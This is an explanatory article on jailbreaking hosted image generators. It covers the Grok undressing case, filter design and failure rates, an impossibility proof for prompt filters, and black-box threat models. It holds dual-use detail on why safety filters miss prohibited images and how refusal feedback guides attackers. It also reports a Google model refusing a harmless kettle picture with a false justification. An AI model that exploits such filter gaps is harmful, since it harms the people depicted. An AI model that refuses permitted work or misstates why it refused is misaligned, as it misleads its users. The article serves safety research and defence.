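# Black-box jailbreaks of text-to-image models: automated search, measured success and defences

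## What is a jailbreak of an image generator?

A text-to-image model is a program that produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI run these models on their own servers and let the public use them through websites, apps and chatbots. Each company has a policy on what its service may not depict, which typically rules out sexual images of children and of real people without their consent. Companies enforce these policies with safety filters, which block prompts or images judged to break them. A jailbreak is a prompt that produces a prohibited image despite the service's safeguards.

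Some people look for jailbreaks to misuse a service. Red-teamers look for them with permission, or for research, to find the service's weaknesses. Both groups can now automate much of the work with language models, which write and revise prompts far faster than a person could.

### One request, from prompt to picture

Suppose a user asks a hosted service for a picture of a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall. The prompt first goes to a text check, which may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a language model that reads the whole request. If the text check blocks the prompt, the service returns a refusal without generating a picture. If the prompt passes, some services have a language model rewrite it in more detail. The text-to-image model then generates a picture, and an image check examines it. If the image check finds a policy breach, the service withholds the picture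 and returns a refusal. Otherwise the user sees the picture.

Some real services have only one of the two checks, and some developers also build a safeguard into the model itself, for instance by leaving certain pictures out of its training data so that it draws them badly or not at all. A company might want both checks because they run at different stages. The text check takes little computation and can stop a request before the service generates an image, but it has only words to go on. The image check examines the picture itself, so it can run only after the model has drawn it.

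An outsider who can send prompts and see responses, but cannot inspect the model or its filters, has black-box access. Each request to the target service is one query. If the service refuses a request, the outsider may not be able to tell which check blocked it.

### Two conditions that must hold together

Suppose a service bans pictures of cats. Its text check blocks prompts that ask for a cat, and its image check withholds pictures that appear to contain one. A prompt jailbreaks this service if it passes the text check and produces a picture of a cat that passes the image check.

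| What happens | Do the safeguards let it through? | Does the picture show a cat? | Jailbreak? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The text check blocks the prompt | No | There is no picture | No |
| The model draws a cat, and the image check withholds it | No | Yes | No |
| The user receives a picture of a fox | Yes | No | No |
| The user receives a picture of a cat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fox is the case most likely to mislead a tester. The request passed every check and a picture came back, so a tester who looks only for refusals will record a success, even though the user didn't get a cat. When the picture was withheld, the model did draw a cat, but the service worked as designed and nobody outside it received the image.

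The definition leaves out what the user intended. Someone may ask for a cosy living room and get one with a cat on the sofa. If the image check misses the cat, both conditions hold and the service has a flaw, even though nobody was trying to find one. The definition also doesn't settle borderline cases, such as whether a lynx, a cartoon cat or a cat's shadow on a wall counts. The person or model that decides whether an image breaks the policy is called the judge.

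Suppose a tester sends the service 100 prompts. Sixty pass the text check, 40 lead to a picture that reaches the tester, and 32 of those pictures show a cat. A careless report could give 60%, 40% or 32% as the share that "worked", but only 32% of the prompts both got a picture to the tester and made it show a cat. The attack success rate is the share of attempts counted as successful, so it depends on the judge and on what counts as one attempt.

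Judges also make mistakes. Suppose the tester uses a model as the judge, and it marks 30 of the 40 pictures as cats, of which 24 really are. Its precision, the share of its positives that are right, is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Its recall, the share of the actual positives that it finds, is 24 out of 32, or 75%. The tester would report a success rate of 30% when the true rate is 32%. The two rates are close only because the six false positives nearly cancel the eight missed cats, and the errors could easily be less balanced on another set of pictures.

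The rest of the vocabulary comes from software testing. Fuzz testing means automatically feeding a program many varied inputs and watching for failures. To test a calendar program this way, a programmer starts with some stored dates, called the seed pool, and alters them to make new ones. If altered leap-year dates produce more odd results than the others, the next round uses more leap years. Changing stored inputs in ways informed by earlier results is called guided mutation. The oracle is the rule that decides whether a test result counts as a failure. For the calendar program, the oracle can simply check for a crash, but for an image service it has to cover both conditions, so it needs a judge. An LLM agent, a large language model that runs in a loop with a task, a memory and tools, can do the programmer's work.

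### When there is nothing to get past

A service can also provide harmful images because it has no safeguard to block them, in which case users don't need a jailbreak. The best-known case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X.

In December 2025, the version of Grok on X gained a function that edits a photograph according to a prompt. Users asked it to undress the people in the photographs, and it did. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that simple text prompts were enough, so users didn't need to disguise the request or run an automated search for prompts that evade a filter.

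The scale is less certain than the method. Vergnolle writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The same number appears in a headline linked from El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026), but there it refers to pictures of minors among an estimated 3 million sexualised photographs. A sexualised picture of a minor does not always meet the legal definition of abuse material, so the two descriptions are not interchangeable.

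Grok may have had some limits. In mid-January, Gold's *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* reported that, according to researchers, fully nude images were rare and the main problem was that Grok readily produced images of minors in bikinis, underwear and sexually provocative poses. That would fit a service with some check on nudity but none on other sexualised images, although the reporting does not establish this.

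xAI's first response was to restrict image generation through Grok on X to paying subscribers. This changed who could ask, not what they could get. Then the replies themselves changed. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found that Grok was answering fewer image requests even from subscribers, and that it sometimes described a scene in words or produced a blander picture than the user had asked for. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, saw fewer bikini images on X but found that Grok treated pornographic requests differently in public posts on X and in private chats on its own website. That second finding matters for the definition. Safeguards belong to a service as well as to a model, and one chatbot can have different ones at different doors.

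According to Gold, the company's safety account had also said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, which does not address the complaint about underwear and poses. Punishment may deter some users, but unlike a filter, it comes after the image has been made.

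Services with filters can fail too, and the word jailbreak fits when someone gets past those filters. In about 13% of attempts, the security company White Circle got past the filters of OpenAI and Google image models and obtained explicit images that the filters were meant to block, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*.

Grok seems to have moved from one category towards the other. In March 2026 a court in Amsterdam barred it from producing undressed images of people without their consent and from producing abuse images of children, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million for each company. According to Sostav's *Голландский суд запретил Grok «раздевать» людей без их согласия*, a Russian trade-press report, the court considered the company's claimed protections but still found it proven that users could get around the filters with the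 function. If that account is right, some of the later images came from jailbreaks in the strict sense, because by then Grok had filters to get past. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) relayed an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on the platform. This is weaker evidence about the filters, since a platform can go on hosting pictures made before a fix.

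### What regulators did about Grok

Regulators acted quickly in January 2026 but have reached few conclusions since. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that governments and regulators in at least eight countries had confirmed some action by the end of the month. Malaysia had restored access by then, after X introduced further safety measures, while Indonesia made restoring access conditional on technical and legal requirements. India's technology ministry sent X a warning. X replied that it had blocked more than 3,500 pieces of content and deleted over 600 accounts, but officials reportedly found this insufficient because it did not address the underlying policy failures. Canada's privacy commissioner expanded an existing inquiry to examine whether the companies had valid consent to use people's personal data.

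The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. It judged X's corrections inadequate, and El Español quotes a spokesman as saying that limiting the images was not enough and that they had to disappear altogether. X could be fined up to 6% of its turnover. Much of the case concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its platform, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports to that point mentioned Grok as a potential risk. She still described the outcome as open in early December, the week an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect.

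Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that Ofcom said on 3 February that its case did not include xAI, because the law restricts how far it can investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone chatbots. Ofcom could therefore investigate the spread of the pictures on X, but had much less power over how a model generates them. Later that month it announced a behavioural audit, in which its researchers would examine X and Grok through accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. The audit resembles black-box testing, except that a regulator can also demand documents.

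The case was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom updated its public page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that accounts without age verification could still access some age-restricted pornography on X, a fault it described as not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content. Ofcom has made no finding on whether X broke the law over Grok's images.

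California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX in November, ten months after the uproar (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*).

### Who is harmed

Most of the harm falls on the people in the photographs, who in the Grok case were mainly women and minors. The fullest counts for children come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and works to remove it. With the counselling service Childline, it runs Report Remove, which lets under-18s in the UK report sexual images of themselves. The foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) states that the service received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed at least some of the imagery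 was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that the imagery in 268 of the 420 reports met the legal threshold for child sexual abuse material, compared with 221 in all of 2025. The foundation warns that such pictures expose children to sexual extortion and intimidation.

The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts also count what they find online themselves. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14% more than the year before. Its *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* announced that the count of still images for six months of 2026 had already passed the total for 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* gives the figures as 6,310 images, up from just over 4,500. The count of 8,029 includes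 videos, so comparing it with the 6,310 would hide the rise.

None of these counts shows how many images came from jailbroken services. The online totals don't record which tool produced each picture or whether a filter had to be bypassed. Some offenders have no filter to bypass, because they can use nudification apps, which the foundation wants governments to ban, or adapt a model for the purpose, which is now a crime under British law. The totals would also include pictures from a service that lacked a safeguard, as Grok did in January. The Report Remove figures are even broader, because they depend on what the child believes and include ordinary image editing as well as AI.

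## Why do safety filters let some plainly worded requests through?

Most safety filters reduce a prompt or an image to a score and block it if the score passes a threshold. The policy behind the filter usually covers much more than the score measures. Some plainly worded requests get through because the score doesn't measure the harm they involve, and others because the harm appears only in the generated image. The company also has to choose the threshold, and a stricter one blocks more legitimate users.

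*Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety research on image generators, names prompt filters and safety checkers as the two widely used controls that leave the model unchanged. These controls correspond to the text and image checks described above, and each comes in simpler and more elaborate forms.

### Word lists and text classifiers

A word-list filter splits the prompt into words and blocks it if any of them is on the list. This takes almost no computation, and the company can always explain why it blocked a request. But the filter matches spellings rather than meanings. If the service that bans cats puts "cat" on its list, the filter will block a request for a cat's-eye road stud and miss any word for a cat that nobody thought to add.

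A text classifier replaces the lookup with a calculation learned from examples. Developers collect prompts, people label them as acceptable or not, and training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to fit its scores to the labels. The classifier gives each new prompt a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the service blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Some services instead give a large language model the written policy and have it judge the prompts, which costs more per request.

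The simplest classifier gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. A room-booking program shows why that isn't enough. Suppose a British company doesn't allow meetings on public holidays. Requests for 25 December and 1 January break the rule, while requests for 25 January and 1 December are fine. The rest of the wording is identical, so only the weights of the day and the month matter. To block both holidays, the classifier needs

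w(25) + w(December) > T and w(1) + w(January) > T,

where T is the threshold. Added together, the four weights must come to more than 2T. To allow the other two dates, it needs

w(25) + w(January) ≤ T and w(1) + w(December) ≤ T,

so the same four weights must come to 2T at most. No set of weights can do both. There is nothing wrong with any of the four words, and the breach exists only in certain combinations of them.

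Modern classifiers are neural networks that process words in relation to one another, so they can represent rules about combinations of words. But they have to learn these rules from examples, and there are far more combinations than examples. A vocabulary of 10,000 words contains almost 50 million pairs and about 167 billion sets of three. Any training set covers a tiny part of these, so the classifier has to extrapolate to the rest.

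### Why ordinary sentences are hard to classify

A word's effect also depends on its role in the sentence. "Move the 25 December meeting to 12 January" contains a holiday date but obeys the rule, because it moves the meeting off the holiday. To get this right, the program has to work out how the parts of the sentence relate. A fluent, detailed request contains many such relations, and the one that matters may join words that are far apart.

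Some of a request's meaning depends on information outside the sentence. A program that checks room bookings for public holidays needs a calendar to interpret "Book the room for the Monday after Easter" and the previous message to interpret "Same time next week". It may also need the office's location to judge a request for 25 December, which is an ordinary working day in some countries. Similarly, a picture of a wound is appropriate in a first-aid manual but may be unacceptable as a joke about a real person. A filter that receives only the prompt can't tell which use the sender intends.

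Image generation adds a difficulty that the booking program doesn't have, because the prompt only partly determines the picture. The model fills in details the prompt leaves out, such as clothing, posture and background, from patterns in its training data. It also starts from a random number, the seed, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) points out that a single prompt can give safe or unsafe images depending on the model and the seed, and that existing test collections typically don't capture this variation because they label only the text.

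The accuracy of any filter that reads only the prompt is limited because the same prompt can produce both acceptable and prohibited pictures, depending on the random seed. Suppose a harmlessly worded prompt leads to a prohibited picture for 10 seeds out of 100. A text check that gives a fixed verdict on that prompt must either refuse 90 acceptable pictures or let 10 prohibited ones through. Analysing the prompt more carefully wouldn't help, because the information that separates the two groups doesn't exist until the model has drawn the pictures.

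Text moderation tools can also do badly on unsafe prompts that nobody has disguised. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) tested several tools on 647 such prompts from I2P, a public collection with seven categories of unsafe content. It used 100 prompts from each category except hate, which had only 47. One measure was AUROC, the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen unsafe prompt above a randomly chosen safe one. Aliyun's commercial text moderation service averaged 52.57%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. This result doesn't show that the service fails on cruder requests, which its developers may have built it to catch.

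### What an image classifier computes

An image check examines the finished picture. Most classifiers of this kind first convert the picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. Pictures or texts with similar content get similar numbers. A second component, called the head, then turns the embedding into a verdict. Many classifiers take their embeddings from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, so developers only have to train the small head. A newer approach is to ask a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, whether the picture breaks a written policy.

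*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared five classifiers of the older type with three built on vision-language models. The team used 158 search terms to collect 12,932 images, 5,815 from a large set of web pictures and 7,117 from a gallery of AI-generated ones. Two researchers labelled each image, and a third resolved disagreements. Discarding the images they couldn't judge left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones, in 11 categories taken from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E.

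The classifiers' performance depended heavily on the category of unsafe image. Qu and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The average was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. A classifier whose precision and recall are both 0.6 misses four in ten unsafe images, and four in ten of the images it flags are safe. Nudity is usually visible in the image itself, whereas an image may count as hateful only because of what a symbol means or whom it targets.

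Some of the older classifiers also did worse on AI-generated pictures than on photographs, because their developers had trained them only on real-world images, which differ from AI-generated ones in style, layout and measurable noise. The vision-language models covered more categories. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, was the best of the eight, but it still missed some hateful symbols.

Even the human annotators agreed only moderately on the right answers, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier trained on such labels picks up their inconsistencies, and some of its apparent errors are answers that a different pair of annotators would have given.

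### Stable Diffusion's 17 concepts

The image filter that has been described in the most detail is the one that came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released publicly in 2022. The filter's code was public but undocumented, so in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues used the code to work out what the filter did.

The filter used CLIP, which converts pictures and words into embeddings in the same space, so that a photograph of a horse lands near the phrase "a horse". Stable Diffusion's developers had stored the embeddings of 17 phrases that described unwanted content. The filter converted each generated picture into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and compared it with each of the 17.

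The comparison used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their size. For lists a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a · b means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take a picture with the embedding (3, 4) and a concept with the embedding (4, 3). The top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A second concept at (4, −3) gives 12 − 12 = 0, so the picture has nothing in common with it.

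Each concept had its own threshold, and the filter blocked the picture v if, for any concept i from 1 to 17,

cos(v, cᵢ) > τᵢ − δ.

Here cᵢ is the concept's stored embedding and τᵢ is its threshold, which was around 0.2 for every concept. The adjustment δ was normally 0. The filter also stored three "special care" concepts that described children. If the picture was close enough to any of them, δ rose to 0.01, which made the filter slightly stricter about the other 17 concepts. With a threshold of 0.20, a picture that scored 0.195 would normally pass, but the filter would block it if it also resembled a child.

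This rule can fail in several ways, most of which Rando and colleagues documented. The simplest failure is that the list of concepts is incomplete. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, so the filter had nothing to compare violence or gore with and didn't block either. A user could ask plainly for a violent scene without having to evade the filter, which makes this closer to Grok's missing safeguard than to a jailbreak.

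Another weakness is that a single embedding represents the whole picture. The similarity therefore reflects everything in the scene, while a policy may prohibit a picture because of one part of it.

The embeddings also carry accidental associations. When Rando and colleagues asked for a harmless picture of Donald Trump jumping into a swimming pool, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". The filter also flagged some abstract images. These results came from where CLIP happened to place the pictures, and lowering the thresholds to catch more nudity would have produced more of them.

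Developers have since moved away from comparing a prompt or picture with one concept at a time. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), for example, evaluates a prompt against sets of harmless and harmful concepts.

### How often filters miss: two measurements

Adversarial Nibbler was a public competition to find prompts that look safe but lead to harmful images. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues describe its first round, which ran from July to October 2023, in *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024). A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from five models (DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion), in random order and without labels. If one of the pictures seemed harmful, the participant could submit it with the prompt. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-image pairs.

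Five professional raters then judged each pair. Quaye and colleagues counted a prompt or image as safe if at least three raters called it safe, and as unsafe otherwise. They also ran the prompts through five text classifiers and the images through seven image classifiers, and counted an item as flagged if any one classifier flagged it.

| Share of submitted pairs | Text classifiers, judging the prompt | Image classifiers, judging the picture |
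| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters: unsafe. Classifiers: unsafe | 14.8% | 60.6% |
| Raters: unsafe. Classifiers: safe | 32.8% | 9.9% |
| Raters: safe. Classifiers: unsafe | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Raters: safe. Classifiers: safe | 43.9% | 25.7% |

On this material, unsafe images were far easier for classifiers to detect than unsafe prompts. Raters considered 47.6% of the prompts unsafe, and the text classifiers found 14.8 out of every 47.6, a recall of 31%. The image classifiers found 60.6 out of every 70.5 unsafe images, a recall of 86%. The reported misses of 32.8% and 9.9% are shares of everything submitted, so they understate how often the classifiers missed unsafe material.

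The bottom row gives the most direct evidence on plainly worded requests. The raters and the text classifiers agreed that the prompt was safe in 657 of the pairs, but the raters judged 64% of the accompanying pictures unsafe. A text check could have caught these only by predicting what the model would draw.

These figures don't measure how often filters fail in ordinary use. Participants submitted only images they thought harmful, and they scored points when raters judged the prompt safe and the image unsafe, so the competition selected for cases that text filters miss. One participant supplied more than a third of the pairs. Raters also saw the image with the prompt, which may have made some prompts seem worse than they would have alone.

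Quaye and colleagues also found that participants and raters often disagreed about what was harmful. Participants marked 821 images as sexually explicit, and at least three raters saw sexual content in 769. Participants marked 407 as stereotyped or biased, and at least three raters agreed on 3, so a filter for stereotypes would have no agreed labels to learn from. The competition continued for three more rounds, and according to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) the collection grew to 6,105 prompts, 3,748 of them unique.

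Image classifiers have become much more capable since then, but they still miss some prohibited images. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, generated 36,000 images with prohibited content. They varied the harmless parts of the scenes, which don't affect whether an image breaks the policy, to test whether they affected detection. Classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini, both general-purpose models that accept images, misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content.

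The lower figure is about one picture in 25, and the higher one is more than one in three. Xie and colleagues designed the set to expose weaknesses, so these figures don't measure how often a filter fails on everyday traffic. Because all the images were prohibited, a classifier that flagged everything would have scored perfectly, and the test can't measure how many acceptable pictures these classifiers would have blocked.

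### Why not make the filter stricter?

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, and 1% of them violate its policy. Its filter catches 95% of the violations and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest.

The filter catches 9,500 of the 10,000 violations and misses 500. It also blocks 2% of the 990,000 legitimate requests, which is 19,800. About two thirds of the 29,300 blocked requests are therefore legitimate, even though the filter lets 98% of legitimate requests through, because legitimate requests are so much more common than violations.

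The company can move the threshold, but this makes one kind of error more common and the other less common. The second and third rows below use invented but plausible rates for the same filter.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Violations missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 95% | 2% | 500 | 19,800 | 68% |
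| More lenient | 80% | 0.5% | 2,000 | 4,950 | 38% |
| Stricter | 99% | 10% | 100 | 99,000 | 91% |

Going from the first row to the last stops 400 more violations but turns away 79,200 more legitimate requests, or 198 for each extra violation caught. A company may well accept that many wrongful refusals to block sexual images of children, and Stable Diffusion's special-care rule was a small step in that direction. It probably won't accept them to block cartoon violence. A single threshold for every category would therefore be a poor compromise, but separate thresholds require the filter to identify the category correctly first.

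The share of blocks that are mistakes rises as violations become rarer. If only 0.1% of requests break the policy, the original filter catches 950 violations and blocks 19,980 legitimate requests, so more than 95% of its blocks are mistakes.

Adding a second filter helps more than moving the first one's threshold. Suppose an image check with the same error rates examines whatever the text check lets through. If the two checks make mistakes independently, the 500 missed violations fall to 25, while the number of legitimate requests blocked roughly doubles, to 39,204. But two classifiers trained on similar examples, or built on the same embeddings, are likely to miss some of the same violations, which would leave the number of misses between 25 and 500.

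### Can a filter ever be complete?

Better training data and larger classifiers should reduce these errors. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses a tool from cryptography to prove that, for some language models, no fast prompt filter can work.

The tool is a time-lock puzzle, which takes little effort to make and a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. This version uses repeated squaring. The puzzle's maker picks two prime numbers, say 7 and 11, and publishes their product, 77, along with a starting number, say 2. The solver squares the number ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the solution is 16. The maker has a shortcut because they know the primes. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and the maker can replace that exponent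 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4. This gives 2⁴ = 16 with almost no work. Anybody can factor 77, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two very large primes. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know those primes must do the squarings one after another, and that extra computers don't help.

The proof takes any ordinary language model and constructs an altered one that behaves exactly like the original on almost all innocent prompts. But an attacker can write prompts that carry an encrypted instruction whose key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle. The altered model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, read the instruction and follow it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in the time it runs, and without the key the encrypted part is practically indistinguishable from the random variation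 among innocent prompts. A filter that lets innocent prompts through must therefore let nearly all of these through too.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles of this kind are secure. Most cryptographers expect so, but nobody has proved it.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough to leave room for a hidden message. For a public chatbot with millions of users this seems safe.
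- The filter runs much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of who checks the filter.
- The filter's developers can test the model by sending it prompts, but the filter can't use the model's internal workings.

Even if all four hold, the theorem proves only that unfilterable models exist, not that any model in use is one of them, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived. They still draw the broad conclusion that filtering without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle, and they point out that weaknesses once considered artificial have led to real attacks in cryptography. Quanta Magazine went further in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), writing that systems with such filters "can never be completely safe". That may be true,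 but the theorem doesn't prove it. The version that Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) published at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, has a more modest title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to image generators. Its definitions cover models that produce text one piece at a time, and the construction needs a model that can decode a message and do a long calculation before answering. It isn't clear that an image model that turns noise into a picture in a set number of steps can do this. One could probably prove a similar result for a service that has a language model rewrite prompts, by using the contrived model as the rewriter, but Ball and colleagues don't attempt it. The assumption about speed is also less likely to hold here, because a service can check prompts with a language model larger than its image generator. The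 theorem doesn't cover a filter that strong.

It is even harder to rule out an effective image check with this argument. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about filters that examine a model's output, but it concerns outputs whose harm is hard to determine, such as a business plan with a hidden discriminatory effect. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. People can usually tell whether a picture shows a naked person, so the obstacle for nudity is classifier accuracy, which can improve. Hateful symbols and stereotypes are less clear-cut, as the raters' disagreements in Adversarial Nibbler showed, but they don't involve cryptography either. None of the misses that Quaye or Xie and their colleagues recorded required a hidden message.

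## Why is black-box access the realistic threat model?

How much a safety filter's gaps matter depends on who is looking for them and what that person can learn. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which states what an attacker knows, can do and wants. A bicycle lock that stops a thief with bare hands may be useless against one with an angle grinder, so calling a lock or a safety filter secure means little without saying which attacker it is meant to stop.

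The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its scheme for generative AI includes a goal that its scheme for older kinds of machine learning lacks, "misuse enablement", which means getting around the owner's restrictions on how a system is used. Jailbreaks serve this goal, but the people who use them can want different things. A red-teamer may need only one prohibited picture, of any kind, to prove a flaw. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs a picture of that classmate, which is harder to get. The same service can therefore look weaker against the red-teamer than against the bully.

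### Three levels of access

An attacker with full access has the model and its filters and can read every number in them. Rando and colleagues had this access to Stable Diffusion's safety filter, so they could report its thresholds. NIST acknowledges that full access is a very strong assumption and says the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case.

Query access is the black-box case, in which the attacker can use each response to choose the next request.

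The weakest attacker has no access to the target before the real attempt. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of a malware writer who can't test the malware on the victim's detection system first. At best, the writer can practise on a similar system and hope that the result carries over.

A courier's website shows how much the level of access can matter. Suppose the site rejects parcels above a secret weight limit, a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 32. Someone with full access can read the limit in the program. Someone with query access can find it in five queries by entering a weight near the middle of the remaining range each time, since each answer rules out half of the possibilities. Someone with no prior access has to guess, perhaps from a rival courier's limit.

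An attacker also learns more from a more detailed response. If the website showed that a parcel was 8 kg too heavy, one query would reveal the limit. Suya and colleagues distinguish three levels of feedback from a classifier: only the winning label, confidence scores for the top few labels, and confidence scores for every label.

Extra detail doesn't always help the attacker, though. In one experiment, Suya and colleagues tested two methods that used the top label's confidence score, with a limit of 100,000 queries each. A third method, which used only the label, mostly did better than both. They concluded that researchers haven't yet worked out how to use partial scores well. So a company can't assume that hiding its filter's scores gives it much protection.

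Prompts are also much harder to search than parcel weights because two sentences have no halfway point. An attacker can't find the edge of a text filter by halving a range, and instead has to try many prompts and learn from the results.

A success rate means little unless we know how much access the attack assumed. Suya and colleagues found that some newer attacks had outperformed older ones only because they assumed more access. When an older method was given the same access, the claimed advantage disappeared. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of 50 papers, therefore records the attacker's knowledge, the number of queries and the accessibility of the target alongside the reported success.

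### What an ordinary customer can see

NIST calls black-box attacks "the most practical" because they use interfaces that are open to everyone for normal use. Every customer of a hosted image service has query access, and someone who automates a search for jailbreaks needs no more than that. OpenAI's developer documentation shows how to send a prompt and save the picture with a few lines of code, and one request can ask for several pictures. Developers can also choose between two moderation settings, but the names of the settings don't reveal how the filter works.

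Customers do know something about the safeguards, because companies publish their policies and sometimes an outline of their filters. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes an early stage that can refuse a request outright, followed by a monitor, a model trained to reason about content policies. The monitor does both the text check and the image check, and also examines any pictures the user supplies. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, OpenAI describes safeguards built on the same foundations with some additions. Such outlines don't include the thresholds at which a filter blocks something or the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. Other services may not disclose what type of filter they use.

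What the customer sees usually has more than one possible explanation.

| What the customer sees | What may have happened |
| --- | --- |
| The picture they asked for | The request was acceptable, or the filters missed a violation |
| A picture that differs from the request | The service rewrote the prompt, the model drew it badly, or a safeguard changed the result |
| A refusal | A check blocked the prompt, a check blocked the picture, or the service has a fault |
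| Fewer pictures than they asked for | A check withheld some of them, or the service failed to make them |

Refusals vary in how much they reveal. *API Issue*, a developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum, reproduces an error message from a request for six pictures that returned none. According to the message, the check on the output had blocked the request, and the category was sexual content. The message included no score or threshold. The developer also complained that the service sometimes returns fewer pictures than requested, without an error explaining why.

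A legitimate developer needs this information to find out why a harmless request failed, but an attacker can use it to learn that their prompt got past the earlier checks. A company can't easily give it to one and withhold it from the other, since both are customers.

Some explanations that models give for refusals are wrong. In March 2025 a developer asked a Google model for a picture that included a kettle. The model refused on the grounds that a kettle can hold boiling water and so can be used as a weapon. The developer posted the reply on Google's forum under the title *Every image generation prompt to 2.0-flash-exp-image-generation* and complained that the model was rejecting all of them as policy violations. If so, the refusal probably had some other cause, and the language model had generated a plausible but false reason for it. Anyone who believed that reason would have been misled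 about what the filter blocks.

Queries can still uncover some of what a company means to hide. NIST describes model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs parts of a model from its responses. Using queries alone, researchers have recovered one layer of commercial language models and a measure of the models' internal size, though an ordinary customer is still a long way from full access. An exact copy is impossible to obtain through queries, and even a copy that behaves identically generally takes a prohibitive amount of computation.

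### What a query budget buys

An attacker with query access can keep trying, so the chance of success on one try understates the risk. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. Let E be the expected number of tries up to and including the first success. The attacker always uses one try. With probability 1 − p it fails, which leaves the attacker exactly where they started, with E more tries to expect. So

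E = 1 + (1 − p)E,

which gives E = 1/p. At p = 0.05, the expected number is 20.

This doesn't mean that 20 tries are sure to work. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, a search has a 40% chance of succeeding within 10 tries and a 64% chance within 20. About half of all searches would succeed within 14 tries, but the average is 20 because a few take much longer.

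| Chance of success per try | Expected tries | Success within 10 | Success within 20 | Tries for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5 | 89% | 99% | 14 |
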